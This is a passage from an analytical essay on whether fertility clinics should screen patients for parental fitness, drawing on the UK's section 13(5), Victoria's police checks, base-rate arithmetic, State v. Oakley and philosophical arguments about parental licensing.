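Both ideas explain why a clinic might ask couple C to wait, but they explain much less well why it should turn them away for good. If it does, Beth isn't born either, so the choice is between Anna and nobody, and a reason to prefer happier children to unhappier ones does not settle that choice. If it is good to add lives worth living to the world, Anna's life even counts slightly in favour of treatment. The case is different if the clinic has only one place and would give it to a couple who would look after their baby, because another child is born instead. But section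 13(5) applies even when the clinic has places to spare.

Cohen objects that if a state could use impersonal reasons to justify its rules, it would have no obvious place to stop. It could require people to choose the embryo with the best prospects, or to enhance their children genetically, and he thinks the principle comes uncomfortably close to eugenics. He thinks parents should do all they can for the children they have, but that this is different from trying to produce the best possible children. Someone who wants couple C to get help for their addiction before conceiving doesn't have to accept compulsory enhancement, but does have to explain why the state may require that help and not enhancement.

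### Other children and the public

Section 13(5) also requires clinics to consider other children whom the birth may affect. The non-identity problem doesn't arise for them, because they exist whether or not the clinic treats their parents. Couple C's older children live elsewhere, so a new sister would probably affect them much less than if they had just come home from foster care, when a baby might take up attention they badly needed. Concern for existing children will therefore justify refusing some patients, but often not the ones who worry the clinic most.

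The public has an interest too, since it may have to pay for foster care. A clinic that refused treatment on that ground would at least be honest about whom it was protecting. But if it counted costs to the public, it would also have a reason to turn away patients who are poor or likely to have a disabled child, even though they might be excellent parents. In *Beyond Best Interests*, Cohen (2012) considers effects on other people the most promising substitute for the child's best interests, but thinks they would justify far less regulation than now exists.

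Alvaré, in *A Response to Professor I. Glenn Cohen’s Regulating Reproduction*, suggests that such rules still have a purpose for society. As Cohen describes her proposal, they encourage people to become fit parents before they conceive, so that they will put their children first afterwards. This might help children whose births the rules do not prevent, since their parents would get the message too. Cohen doubts that rules about conception affect how people treat existing children, and thinks that even if they did, this would justify little more than giving people information. A form that patients fill in at a clinic seems a particularly weak way to reach parents in general, because most of them will never see it.

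### Whether these reasons apply only to patients

These replies apply to natural conception as much as to IVF. If couple C wrong Anna by creating her through IVF and then neglecting her, they would wrong her just as much if they conceived her through sex. Beth would be better off than Anna either way. A baby conceived naturally takes just as much of her parents' attention away from her siblings, and foster care costs the same. Jackson's couple A, with six children in care, are a worse prospect than couple C on all these grounds, and nobody assesses them before they conceive.

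Cohen agrees with Jackson that the state interferes with people when it stops them from buying IVF. He thinks that those who treat the difference between natural and artificial reproduction as important have overlooked this. He leaves open whether the freedom to buy IVF deserves as much protection as the freedom to conceive naturally, but says that the state needs a genuine justification for restricting either.

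Cohen (2019), in *The Regulation of Reproduction and Best Interests Analysis*, observes that states control both sexual and assisted reproduction, though particularly the latter. Incest laws restrict whom people may conceive with through sex, so a defender of screening can't simply say that the law can't regulate sexual reproduction.

Anyone who uses one of these replies to defend section 13(5) must therefore also explain why patients are different. One explanation might be that the doctor would share the blame for Anna's neglect, but so would a surgeon who unblocked her mother's fallopian tubes. Another could be that the state would need force to stop couple A but not couple C. That is a claim about what the state may do to adults, and it doesn't change what is in Anna's interests.

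## What screening finds, and whether unfit parents can be identified in advance

Couple C were an easy case because the clinic knew that two of their children were already in care. Usually a clinic would have to find such people among thousands of ordinary patients, many of whom have never had a child. LaFollette assumed that researchers could develop a moderately reliable test to identify them. Most evidence about how screening works comes from British clinics after the 2008 reform and from the Australian state of Victoria, which ran police checks on all fertility patients for ten years and then stopped.

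### What British clinics find

Lee, Macvarish and Sheldon (2012), in *Assessing Child Welfare Under the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act*, interviewed staff at 20 clinics, about a quarter of those in the UK. They spoke to an average of three people in different jobs at each clinic. The staff had worked under the new rules for just under two years, and the results are now about fifteen years old.

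Half the clinics used the HFEA's short form, and almost all the others used a version of it. Some had added questions about how long a couple had lived together, whether they smoked, or whether they had a criminal conviction of any kind. Some of these additions seemed to come from NHS funding criteria, which staff did not always distinguish from the HFEA's questions. A nurse said her clinic didn't call up patients who staff believed were smoking.

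Refusals on welfare grounds were rare:

| Refusals a year on welfare grounds | Number of clinics |
|---|---|
| None | 7 |
| Fewer than one | 2 |
| 1–2 | 8 |
| 3–4 | 2 |
| 7 | 1 |

That makes between 21 and 33 refusals a year across the 20 clinics. The Centre for Parenting Culture Studies (2012), the Kent group that ran the study, estimated that about 35,000 people a year have IVF in the UK. If the other clinics behaved like these 20, UK clinics were refusing roughly two to four patients in every thousand.

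Staff had concerns about more patients than they refused, but how many more varied considerably by clinic. Three small clinics, with 400 to 730 treatment cycles a year, each reported 10 to 15 worrying cases. Two clinics with 1,500 to 2,000 cycles each reported no more than five. Per cycle, the small clinics reported concerns at least four times as often. Their patients may have been different, but it seems more likely that their staff worried about different things.

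The concerns that every clinic had come across were mostly medical. They were mental illness, inherited or transmissible disease, drugs or alcohol, and physical illness or disability. The concerns that most people would think of first were much less common. Only 11 clinics had met a patient with a conviction for harming a child, and only 10 had met violence in the family.

Lee and colleagues describe three hard cases. In one, a man in his late twenties told clinic staff that as a teenager he had sexually assaulted a young child and been convicted of it. The staff would have gone ahead with treatment if social services had confirmed that children were now safe with him, but social services would not give a judgement until there was a pregnancy or a child. The couple never got treatment. In another case, a man had an old conviction for a violent crime that did not involve a child. The clinic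 could not establish whether mental illness had caused the crime, and decided not to go ahead.

Neither clinic had concluded that the man was dangerous. But once a worry came up, the couple in effect had to prove they were safe, and nobody would give them the proof.

In the third case, a woman had a serious heart problem, and pregnancy might have killed her. The hospital's ethics committee thought treatment acceptable, but the clinic refused, mainly for the sake of the child she already had. The non-identity problem does not apply to this kind of refusal, because the child it is meant to protect already exists.

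### What clinic staff think of the duty

Very few of the staff thought the assessment unnecessary or illiberal. Many regarded the future child as a "third patient". One doctor said that being unable to check people who conceive naturally was no reason to waste the chance to check patients. But the person responsible at one clinic called the assessment "a complete waste of time" and thought an ordinary consultation would pick up any problem.

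Clinic staff were less sure what they were supposed to assess. Some took "supportive parenting" to be a new name for the need for a father. Others understood it as "supported parenting" and wanted to know who would help if the parents fell ill. One doctor asked patients what would happen if they lost a leg in an accident. Ellie Lee, who led the study, said in Medical Xpress' *How fertilisation clinics address 'welfare of the child' pre-conception* (2012) that nobody is really clear what it means to assess a child's welfare before conception.

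Staff often justified the duty by mentioning paedophiles, whom they hardly ever encountered. But as one counsellor pointed out, a man with an old arrest for abusing children is unlikely to write it on a form, and clinics could not run a criminal record check on everyone. The form relies on patients' honesty, so it works best on those who are willing to disclose damaging information about themselves.

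### Ten years of police checks in Victoria

From January 2010, Victoria's Assisted Reproductive Treatment Act 2008 required every woman and her partner to undergo a police check and a child protection order check before treatment. A "presumption against treatment" applied if either had committed a specified sexual or violent offence, or if a court had ever removed a child from their care. The clinic then had to refuse treatment unless an independent tribunal, the Patient Review Panel, found no barrier to it.

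Thompson and McDougall (2015), in *Restricting Access to ART on the Basis of Criminal Record*, believed this law was the only one of its kind in the world. The listed offences included rape and manslaughter but also threats to kill and recklessly causing serious injury, so a conviction might have nothing to do with children. A man's conviction also counted against his partner. The law did not require checks on sperm and egg donors.

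Nobody seems to have published a full count of the people the law stopped. Yee's *Sex offenders edge closer to IVF access* cites a newspaper report that the authorities had made almost 24,000 checks in roughly the first 18 months and that the Panel had barred more than 50 people. The Panel's rulings were secret, and even the health minister did not know how many there were. According to Hales's *‘Cruel and humiliating’ police checks for IVF patients to be scrapped*, more than 70,000 people had gone through the checks by the time the government moved to repeal the law.

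The Victorian Government's *Applications received per year (2010-17)* and its continuation to 2025 give the Panel's own figures for requests to lift the presumption. The Panel received 44 in 2010, 36 in 2011, and 272 in all before the checks ended, or about one for every 260 people checked. The checks flagged more than 272 people, since some must have faced the presumption and given up without applying.

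The newspaper's figure of 50 people barred is hard to reconcile with the other evidence. The Panel can have received only about 60 requests in its first 18 months, so it must have refused nearly all of them, unless the newspaper also counted people who never made a request. But by 2019 some clinics were telling the government that, in their experience, the Panel did not uphold most presumptions. The Panel may have become more lenient after a higher tribunal began to overrule it.

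One such ruling, in 2011, concerned a man of 33 who had gone to prison for having sex with a teenager in his care. He and his wife had started IVF before his arrest and wanted to continue after his release. The Panel refused, but the tribunal let them go ahead because there was no suggestion that he was a threat to minors and the review was not meant to punish him again. *Tribunal upholds Patient Review Panel refusal to provide IVF treatment to couple*, by the law firm Russell Kennedy, describes a later case in which the tribunal agreed with the Panel. The man had threatened to inflict serious injury, and the tribunal thought that violence and conflict would put a child at significant risk.

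The checks also stopped people who had done nothing wrong. The Parliament of Victoria's record of the debate on 17 March 2020 shows that Emma Kealy, an opposition MP, described a couple who had lived abroad for more than ten years, in Spain as she remembered it. They could not have IVF because they could not get an adequate police record from there.

### Why Victoria dropped the checks

In 2018 the Victorian government asked Michael Gorton, a lawyer who had once chaired the Panel, to review fertility treatment. Gorton (2018), in *Helping Victorians create families with assisted reproductive treatment*, said that the checks were outside his terms of reference, but patients and clinics complained about them anyway, more than about almost anything else. In July 2019 the government promised to consult on removing them. The common account that Victoria ended the checks because of this independent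 review is therefore only roughly true.

The law firm Page Provan's *Victoria considers abolishing child protection and criminal history checks for ART/surrogacy* reproduces the feedback. Clinics and others called the checks humiliating and said they were not based on sound evidence. Patients could wait more than four weeks for a child protection check, and appearing before the Panel could delay treatment by several months. These critics also pointed out that nobody had to pass a police check before a vasectomy reversal, the same inconsistency that exists in Britain between IVF and tubal surgery.

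Parliament passed the repeal on 4 June 2020, and it took effect on 8 July. Martin Foley, the minister who introduced it, argued mainly from equality. In his speech, printed in the Parliament of Victoria's *Assisted Reproductive Treatment Amendment Bill 2020* (2020), he said that treating people who need assisted reproduction differently from people who conceive naturally was "unacceptable discrimination". He added that Victoria had strengthened child protection in other ways since 2010, for example by requiring more people to report suspected abuse. He gave no figures on whether the checks had protected any children.

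The SBS opinion piece *States have the right to decide who can parent* defended the checks, comparing them with the background checks on adults who coach children's sport, and asked how else anyone would uncover dangerous applicants. Even David Davis, an MP who had opposed the checks in 2008, accepted that they might detect one or two cases in which a child would be better off.

Clinics in Victoria may still refuse a patient if they reasonably believe a child would be at risk of abuse or neglect, and the patient can ask the Panel to review the decision. The Panel received two such requests in 2024 and none in 2021, 2022, 2023 or 2025. Either clinics rarely refuse patients on this ground, or very few of those they refuse ask for a review.

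*Best interests of the future child in ART* (Van Keppel and Yovich, 2020) describes a clinic in Perth, Western Australia, that never used police checks. In 39 years it treated more than 30,000 couples, and 40 patients caused staff serious concern. It refused only two women outright, both with a history of infanticide. Most of the others who went untreated withdrew during long discussions with counsellors. Staff learned about one history of child sexual abuse only after treatment had finished, and no child was born only because the treatment happened to fail. A police check might have caught this case.

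### How the children fare

Screening fertility patients would be easier to defend if their children were in more danger than other children. The clinics that answered the Victorian consultation said there was no evidence of this. They were not neutral, but the burden of proof should be on people who want to single out fertility patients.

Van Keppel and Yovich say that clinics in Australia and New Zealand carried out 82,215 treatment cycles in 2017 without any public report of harm, and conclude that the laws in some states made no difference. This is weak evidence, because neglect at home rarely gets into the news, and if it did, reporters might never learn that the child was conceived by IVF.

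Even good evidence about the average child would be a poor test of whether screening works. If British clinics refuse two to four patients in a thousand, the average depends almost entirely on the families they accept, and it would hardly change if every refusal were a mistake. A study might show that fertility patients as a group are excellent parents, but it couldn't show that the screening form contributed to that.

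Group averages can also mislead assessors. Staff in the Kent study often described lesbian couples as ideal patients and worried about single women's motives, money and friends. To support this view, one counsellor cited the psychologist Susan Golombok, whose work, by the counsellor's account, found that lesbian couples were the best parents and that single women struggled. Even if that summary is accurate, the range within each group is bound to be far wider than the gap between the averages, so the difference gives a clinic very little reason to doubt a particular single woman.

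It is even harder to find out whether a refusal was right. If a clinic treats a patient who later neglects her child, somebody could in principle discover the mistake, but if it refuses her and she never has a child, nobody can observe how she would have raised one. Assessors therefore get almost no feedback on the people they turn away, and could go on making the same mistake for decades.

Thompson and McDougall also argue that a criminal record is a risk factor for abuse but doesn't show that a particular person will abuse a particular child. They would allow refusal on the basis of criminal history only when nobody expects the patients to raise the child themselves, because treatment would then be futile.

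### An illustration with 10,000 applicants

In an invented example, 10,000 people apply for treatment, and 1% of them would seriously harm a child. A test identifies 80% of these people and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Many people would call such a test fairly reliable.

The test flags 80 of the 100 dangerous applicants and misses the other 20. It also flags 990 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only about 7% of the 1,070 people it flags are dangerous. A clinic that refused everyone it flagged would turn away about 12 harmless people for each dangerous one.

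This happens because there are 99 harmless applicants for every dangerous one, so even a modest error rate among them produces a lot of errors. The general formula is:

share of flags that are correct = (base rate × catch rate) ÷ (base rate × catch rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)

The base rate is the proportion of applicants who would do serious harm. The table shows what happens if it rises from 1% to 10%, and what happens if it stays at 1% but the clinic uses a much narrower test, which catches only 20% of dangerous applicants and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others.

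| | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Missed | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test, 1% dangerous | 80 | 990 | 20 | 7% |
| Original test, 10% dangerous | 800 | 900 | 200 | 47% |
| Narrow test, 1% dangerous | 20 | 10 | 80 | 67% |

The same test does much better when the base rate is higher, because there are more dangerous people for it to find. This is one reason a method that works among families social workers already know may fail badly among fertility patients, who come from the whole population.

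Having had a child removed is a good example of a narrow criterion. Very few applicants meet it, and for those who do, a court has already examined evidence of how they looked after a child. Victoria used this criterion. The Australian broadcaster SBS reported on a woman known as TRV, who had a history of emotional abuse and neglect. The tribunal refused her treatment because it thought she lacked insight into what her children had been through. It may have been wrong about her, since people change, but it had much more evidence than a questionnaire would provide.

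However, the narrow test misses 80 of the 100 dangerous applicants (last row of the table), and it can never identify a dangerous applicant who has not had a child before.

A clinic can also make a second inquiry into the people it has flagged. If that inquiry cleared 90% of the 990 harmless people and confirmed 90% of the 80 dangerous ones, 171 people would still be flagged, and 72 of them (42%) would be dangerous. Britain and Victoria both worked in roughly this way, Britain with a form followed by further inquiries and Victoria with a check followed by the Panel. But a second inquiry helps only if it finds new information, and British clinics often found that nobody would give them any.

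None of this settles how many mistakes are acceptable. Shields would accept many to save children from abuse, but a clinic that refuses its 80 dangerous applicants does not give any child a better home.

### Whether the check is cosmetic

Jackson argues that the British check is cosmetic. A low refusal rate is only weak evidence for this, because even a good check would refuse very few fertility patients if nearly all of them would be decent parents.

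The Kent study's description of how the check works is better evidence for her. The form catches people who tell the truth, clinics of similar size record very different numbers of concerns, and some refusals depend on whether a social worker answers a letter. A check like that may occasionally stop someone dangerous, but it can't be doing much to protect children in general. It does affect patients, though, including the man who lost his chance of treatment because he disclosed what he had done as a teenager.

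A defender could reply that the check deters dangerous people from applying, before any clinic has to refuse them. Staff in the Kent study thought that more patients dropped out on their own, or for lack of funding, than clinics turned away, but they had no way to count them. Deterrence also depends on people expecting to be caught, so a form that relies on honesty is more likely to deter a woman who once had a breakdown than a man who intends to lie. Victoria's police checks would have deterred him better, but they also meant checking tens of thousands of other people.

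The more promising reply is that asking questions lets clinics offer help. Most British staff wanted to find a way to treat the patients they worried about, but were often disappointed because a GP could not provide what the patient needed or social services were not interested. But this is an argument for better services, and Van Keppel and Yovich think helping the prospective mother with her medical and social problems does more for the child than a law that lets a clinic refuse her.

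Patients are less likely to ask for help from someone who may turn them away. A British counsellor complained of becoming "kind of a judge" in patients' eyes, and clinics in Victoria, Australia, said having to explain the police checks damaged counsellors' relationships with patients. A clinic in Perth encourages all new IVF patients to see a counsellor free of charge, and its counsellors have no mandate to decide who is fit to be a parent.

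The base rate also matters much less if a flag leads to an offer of help. A clinic that offered support to all 1,070 people flagged in the illustration would waste some time on the 990 who were wrongly flagged, but it might help the other 80. If it refused to treat them all, the 990 could lose their only chance of having a child.

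## Whether rights or enforcement explain why sex is left unregulated

A test for unfit parents would make the same kinds of mistake about couple A, who conceive through sex, as about couple B, who need IVF. Its mistakes are a reason to be careful with everyone, but they don't explain why the state checks patients and leaves other people alone. There are three common explanations, and people often run them together:

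1. Cost: policing sex would take too much money and effort, and would achieve too little.
2. Intrusion: the state could police conception, but only by violating people's bodies or their sexual privacy.
3. Decision: people are entitled to decide for themselves whether to have a child, so the state shouldn't make them ask permission even if it never has to touch or watch anyone.

Whether Couple B are protected depends on which of these explanations is right. A clinic can check them cheaply and without touching them, so only the decision explanation protects them.

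### The cost of policing sex

On the enforcement view, couple A's decision deserves no special respect, and the state leaves them alone because stopping them would be more trouble than it is worth. Officials can't tell when a couple stops using contraception, and a couple who didn't plan a pregnancy couldn't have applied for a permit beforehand. Almost any response to a breach would also hurt the child. A fine would take money from a home with a new baby, and prison would take away a parent.

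None of this applies in a clinic, where the patients make an appointment, nobody is pregnant yet, and regulators can revoke the clinic's licence. So the difficulty of enforcement seems to explain the difference between the two couples well.

Jackson rejects ease of enforcement as a justification for regulating assisted reproduction. According to LSE's account of her book, she accepts that the state has more opportunities to scrutinise people who need help to conceive, but denies that it should therefore use them. In her view, decisions about whether, when and with whom to have children matter too much to people's lives for the state to interfere just because it can do so relatively easily.

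Ease of enforcement is never a reason to regulate by itself. But someone who defends clinic checks can say that the reason is the child's welfare, and that ease only explains why the state acts on it in clinics. Governments often enforce tax law in the same uneven way. They collect income tax from employees through their employers, while a builder who takes cash may evade it. An employee can fairly complain about the builder, but he still owes his own tax.

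The tax comparison works only because the builder owes tax too. A defender of clinic checks who uses it has to say that couple A also ought to get approval before they conceive, and that the state merely has no practical way to make them. Many supporters of the checks would probably not say that. Those who do say it agree with LaFollette, and should want everybody to need a licence as soon as the state can practically require one.

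The enforcement explanation also fits British practice badly. Jackson says nobody would dream of making a test for blocked fallopian tubes or an ovulation-predictor kit conditional on a woman's aptitude as a parent. Yet a pharmacist could ask a few questions at the till about as easily as a nurse can in a clinic, so if the state checked people wherever checking was easy, it would check them at the pharmacy too.

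### Bodies and decisions

The intrusion explanation has the advantage of relying on rights almost everyone accepts. It explains why the state may not sterilise a man who has beaten his children, without requiring anyone to respect his wish for another child.

The philosopher Earl (2021) defends a broader version of this view in *Against Procreative Moral Rights*. Earl argues that interfering with people's choices about having children is usually wrong because it usually violates some other right. The paper lists four such rights: to control one's own body, to have privacy at home, to become or avoid becoming a parent, and to experience or avoid pregnancy. Earl argues that there is no separate right to procreate beyond these, and that the apparent right is "a kind of illusion created by the frequent overlap of other rights".

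People who prefer the decision explanation usually begin with how much the choice matters to the person making it, as Jackson does. A second, political argument is that letting a government decide who may have children gives it some control over who its future citizens will be, which it could use against people it dislikes. It could do this through tax penalties and application forms, without physically interfering with anyone.

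Doubts about what morally justifies a right to reproduce weaken the decision explanation. Quigley (2008), in *A Right to Reproduce*, complains that discussions of this right have concentrated on its scope and implications and said little about its moral justification. Earl doubts that personal importance is enough to justify it. Some people care deeply about visiting Machu Picchu or living in a thinly populated neighbourhood, but governments may still limit tourism at delicate ruins or require denser housing.

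The comparison with Machu Picchu isn't very close, because having a child matters to many more people and usually matters to them for life. Couple B also object to an official judging whether they are fit to be parents, and a limit on visitors to a ruin involves no such judgment of individuals.

The three explanations have different implications for other ways to control who has children. "None" in the table means that the explanation implies no objection, though there could be other objections.

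| Method of control | Objection if only cost matters | Objection if only intrusion matters | Objection if the decision matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory sterilisation | None, since one operation is enough | Yes | Yes |
| Birth permits enforced by fines alone | None, if officials can collect the fines | None | Yes |
| A probation condition against having more children | Only if the penalty doesn't work | None, unless it leads to pressure for an abortion | Yes, unless a criminal can lose the right |
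| Searching homes to stop private insemination | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Checks on customers of a firm that delivers sperm | None | None | Yes |
| Removing a baby at birth from dangerous parents | None, if there is a good home for it | None | Only if the evidence of danger is weak |

### Sterilisation and birth permits

In the twentieth century, American states sterilised more than 60,000 people, many of them because officials considered them unfit to have children. Sterilisation is easy to enforce because it takes one operation and nobody has to watch the patient afterwards. People condemn these programmes for reasons other than inefficiency, so the difficulty of enforcement can't be the whole reason the state should leave people's fertility alone.

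The suffering of the victims was itself an unacceptable cost, but counting the experience of a forced operation as a cost turns the cost explanation into the intrusion explanation. The two are separate only if the cost explanation is about things like money, police time and results.

Forced sterilisation both violates the body and takes away the decision whether to have children, so we can't use it to work out which matters more. Jackson thinks it was wrong for both reasons.

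China's birth permits come closer to separating the rights explanation from the enforcement one. From about 1980 to 2015 the government limited many couples to one child, then set higher limits. Couples needed official permission for a birth. Local officials enforced the rules with forced abortions, forced sterilisations, compulsory contraceptive devices and heavy fines. Parents who had a child without permission often could not register it, which made it hard for the child to go to school or see a doctor.

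Much of the outrage at China was over forced abortion and sterilisation, which the intrusion explanation covers, but some was over the limits themselves. Fair Start Movement's *The Right to Have Children* (2018) reports that United Nations agencies suggested that China's limits on the number of children conflict with people's right to decide that number. That complaint would also apply to a government that enforced such limits only with fines.

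Earl would not accept this argument. If there is no right to procreate, a policy does not violate people's rights merely by changing how many children they plan to have. A fine might still be unfair, or cruel to poor families, but those are objections to the fine itself.

The official statements of the right don't settle the matter. Earl quotes wording from a 1994 United Nations conference under which people may "decide freely and responsibly" how many children to have and when, but somebody who wants to license parents could cite the word "responsibly" in support. Fair Start Movement, an advocacy group, quotes another version, which concerns "whether one person's body shall be the source of another life" and so covers both the decision and the body. The group considers the usual model of family planning deeply problematic because it is concerned only with what parents choose.

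China's permits are also an imperfect test of parental licensing, because they mainly limited how many children a couple could have and did not depend on whether the couple would look after them. Someone could reject such limits and still think that a person who has seriously injured two children should need permission before having a third.

### State v. Oakley

The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State v. Oakley* (2001) tests that view better because it concerns a man with a bad record as a father. David Oakley had nine children with four women and owed more than $25,000 in child support. He pleaded no contest to three charges of intentionally refusing to pay. The prosecution wanted six years in prison, but the trial judge recognized that Oakley could hardly support his children from there. He gave Oakley three years on one charge, suspended an eight-year term on the others, and added five years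 of probation. During probation, Oakley could not have another child unless he showed that he was supporting the children he had and could support the new one.

The court upheld this condition by four votes to three. It did not involve sterilizing Oakley or monitoring him at home. In dissent, Justice Bradley pointed out that he could still have sex and would violate the condition only when a child was born.

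She uses all three explanations in her dissent. She thought the condition would not work. She quoted a federal court's remark that only a probation officer following a man 24 hours a day could prevent him from fathering children, and that returning him to prison would leave him unable to support them. She also feared that Oakley would press a pregnant woman to have an abortion to save him from eight years in prison. Finally, she objected to a "credit check" on a basic human right.

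Abortion matters to the intrusion explanation because the condition, though it doesn't interfere with Oakley's body, may lead to interference with the body of a woman who has committed no crime. In 1984 a California court struck down a probation condition that forbade a woman to become pregnant, partly because a secret abortion might have been her only practical way to avoid prison.

Justice Sykes also dissented, but her argument rested only on the decision to have a child. The state can order Oakley to pay, prosecute him if he refuses, and take away a child he neglects. But she knew of no authority for forbidding anyone to conceive or bear a child without the state's prior consent, however irresponsible the parent. Legal Momentum, a women's rights organisation that led a brief asking the US Supreme Court to hear the case, similarly objected to requiring permission in advance.

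The majority did not deny that people have a right to have children. Justice Wilcox wrote that Oakley's argument might well have succeeded if he had not intentionally refused to pay. Justice Bablitch, who voted with the majority, said he would probably have joined the dissenters if the state had restricted a man merely because he couldn't afford more children. The judges therefore agreed that the law protects the decision to have children, but disagreed about how much of that protection a convicted man keeps.

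The majority compared the condition with prison, which would have prevented Oakley from having children at all. That comparison doesn't prove much, because prison takes away many freedoms as a side effect that a judge couldn't take away as a condition of release. For example, a judge couldn't release a burglar on condition that he leave his church. The majority argued more convincingly that the condition was closely connected with Oakley's crime. It cited a 1998 Oregon case in which a man who had broken his son's arm and his baby daughter's leg had to complete drug and anger treatment and get a court's written approval before fathering another child.

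A FindLaw commentary said that the Oakley condition brought Nazi Germany and eugenics to mind, but was more defensible than it first appears. That seems fair, at least for the Oregon father. Perhaps people can lose some control over whether they have more children by committing serious crimes against the ones they have. But that is no argument for a general licence, which would make people qualify before they had done anything wrong. It also does little to justify section 13(5), since most fertility patients have no such convictions.

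Both dissents also relied on *Zablocki v. Redhail*, a 1978 US Supreme Court case. Wisconsin required people who owed child support to get a court's permission to marry, by proving that they were up to date with their payments and that their children were unlikely to need public support. The Court struck the law down. Enforcing it cost little, because couples already needed a marriage licence, and it did not interfere with anyone's body. The case shows that a court may protect a personal decision from a permit requirement even when the requirement is cheap to enforce and involves no physical intrusion. It doesn't prove that there is a right to have children, because it is about marriage.

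### Insemination without a clinic

In Britain, a woman can get sperm from a friend and inseminate herself at home without anybody assessing her. She isn't having sex, so sexual privacy in the narrow sense can't explain this. But a state that wanted to stop her would have to search her home or examine her, and it would rarely find anything. Privacy at home, bodily integrity and the difficulty of enforcement are therefore all reasons to leave her alone.

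The three explanations predict different rules for a firm that delivers sperm. Such a firm needs a licence but has no duty to consider the child's welfare. Parliament could easily have required it to question its customers without touching them. If cost or intrusion explained the law, we would expect those questions to be required, as they are in clinics. But Parliament doesn't seem to have been protecting the woman's decision either, because a clinic has to assess her before its nurse inserts the same sperm. None of the three explanations fits the British rules consistently.

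Earl describes an imaginary case in which restricting reproduction doesn't require intruding on anyone's home or body. Jada is a single woman who cannot carry a pregnancy to term. She wants a clinic to create an embryo from her egg and a donor's sperm, and a surrogate to carry it. Doctors and surrogates are willing, and she will pay. But the law forbids implanting such an embryo in a surrogate, because the government wants to save medical resources and get orphans adopted sooner. An appeals board refuses to make an exception, and Jada gives up rather than risk a fine or prison.

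Earl argues that, leaving aside any right to procreate, the law violates none of the woman's rights. The embryo isn't part of her body, and she wanted to use doctors and paid surrogates, not to act in the privacy of her home. Her illness, not the law, prevents her from becoming pregnant. She can still become a parent by adopting or through a surrogate who provides the egg. The law may be bad policy, but Earl doesn't think it violates her rights. If a right to procreate existed, the law would clearly violate it, so Earl concludes that there is no such right.

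Many readers will think that the law wrongs Jada, and Earl offers them little reply except that the burden of proof is theirs. But even if Earl is right about her, his argument doesn't apply to couple B. Jada's government restricts a method without judging whether she would be a good mother. A clinic that refuses couple B on welfare grounds has decided that they should not become parents, and Earl, like Botterell and McLeod, accepts a right to become a parent.

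So a defender of the decision explanation could drop the claim that people have a right to genetic children, and argue that they have a right to decide to become parents. That right would also have to cover people who want to adopt, though the interests of a child who already exists can justify asking them more questions.

### A licence that applies after the birth

LaFollette's proposed parenting licence is a serious problem for the enforcement explanation, because it would cover only raising a child, so the state would not have to police conception.

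In *The Harm Principle and Parental Licensing*, the philosopher Andrew Jason Cohen describes how parental licensing might work. (He is not the I. Glenn Cohen who wrote about the best interests of future children.) Getting pregnant and giving birth without a licence would be legal. People would ideally pass the licensing test before the birth, but might have until the baby was a month or two old. If they tried to raise the baby without a licence, the state would remove it and licensed parents would adopt it. Hospitals could report births to the licensing office.

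The state can find a baby far more easily than it can learn what a couple did about contraception. Most mothers give birth with a midwife or doctor present, and parents have to register the birth. Some parents would try to hide a child, but that is hard to do for long when doctors, neighbours and teachers might notice. The state could therefore control who brings up children without controlling sex, so the difficulty of policing sex doesn't explain why it leaves children with their biological parents by default.

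LaFollette deals with enforcement quickly. He admits it raises difficult problems, but says that if protecting children is important enough, we should assume there is a reasonable way to do it until someone shows otherwise. The problems he passes over mostly concern what happens to the families.

The worst problem is the number of babies, since about 560,000 are born in England each year. If the state gave their parents the hypothetical test described earlier, and 1% of the parents were dangerous, it would flag the parents of about 60,000 babies, fewer than 5,000 of whom would be in real danger. English courts now approve the adoption of only about 3,000 children from care each year.

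Andrew Cohen accepts that existing questionnaires are not good enough for this, chiefly because they produce too many false alarms. For now he would use them only for purposes like offering help. He also assumes that a newborn does not suffer from moving to another home, because hospitals have occasionally given babies to the wrong parents without traumatising the babies. But nobody knew about the mistake in those cases, whereas a mother knows when the state has taken her baby. Cohen doesn't deny that most women become attached to a child before it is born. He hopes that people will come to see the loss of a licence as something other than a punishment, but it is hard to imagine many mothers doing so.

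There may also be no good time to hold the test. Cohen reports that Daniel Engster, the political theorist who would license only adopters, found problems with testing at every stage. A test before pregnancy misses everyone who conceives by accident. A woman who fails a test during pregnancy may feel pushed into an abortion she doesn't want, so licensing might interfere with women's bodies even though it was supposed not to. A test after the birth means taking babies away from mothers who fail. And if hospitals report births, some women will avoid hospitals, which Cohen admits could make childbirth more dangerous.

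Jurgen De Wispelaere and Daniel Weinstock have suggested monitoring families unobtrusively instead. Cohen calls that a contradiction in terms, and says he would feel intruded upon if someone monitored him. He may be exaggerating, since British health visitors already offer to see every family with a new baby, and most parents seem to regard them as help.

These harms are a good reason not to adopt LaFollette's scheme now, but they have little to do with the difficulty of policing sex. A much more accurate test and plenty of good adoptive homes would reduce many of them. Anyone who would object even then must think that parents have a claim to make their own decision and bring up their own child.

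That claim is not absolute. English courts remove some newborns when the danger is serious enough, and people can approve of this even if they would never forbid couple A to conceive. Justice Sykes drew the same distinction. Once a baby is born, it has needs of its own, and removing it can give it a better life, whereas preventing its conception could not.

But under the decision explanation, raising a child has to be protected as well as conceiving one, until there is good evidence of danger. People who decide to have a child normally want to raise it, and the freedom to conceive would be worth very little if the state then took the baby away. Couple B could ask for the same treatment, with IVF now and social workers later if there is a reason to involve them.

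### If a permit switched off contraception

Suppose a safe, completely reliable contraceptive pill makes a person infertile until they take a second pill, and nearly everyone chooses to take the first as a teenager. Would it be acceptable for the state to require a permit for the second?

Changing the default might do a lot of good without any permit. *Reverse Birth Control* quotes the sociologist Frank Furstenberg, who suggested in 1992 that relatively few teenagers would become parents if they had to take a pill for a month to become pregnant. *Toward Voluntary Parenthood* recommends something similar in real life, which is to give women more effective control over reproduction until all parenthood is voluntary. It rejects the psychologist David Lykken's proposal to license married parents and turn away single or inept ones. Neither idea involves an official judging anybody, but they would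 not stop Jackson's couple A from having a seventh child if the couple really wanted one.

With the permit, the state could stop them. It would be easy to enforce, because pharmacists would supply the second pill only to people with a permit. Nobody would have to watch bedrooms, perform operations or take babies from their mothers. Anyone who objected to licensing couple A only because of the difficulty or intrusiveness of enforcement should now accept the permit, as long as the test is good enough.

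Someone worried only about intrusion should probably accept it too. If the contraceptive were an implant and the state refused to let a doctor take it out, a woman would have something in her body against her will, so the example uses a pill that has already taken effect. Some people will still feel that keeping someone infertile interferes with their body, whatever they agreed to at fifteen. Someone who cares only about the cost of enforcement has no reason to object if the state makes everyone take the first pill, but someone who cares about intrusion does.

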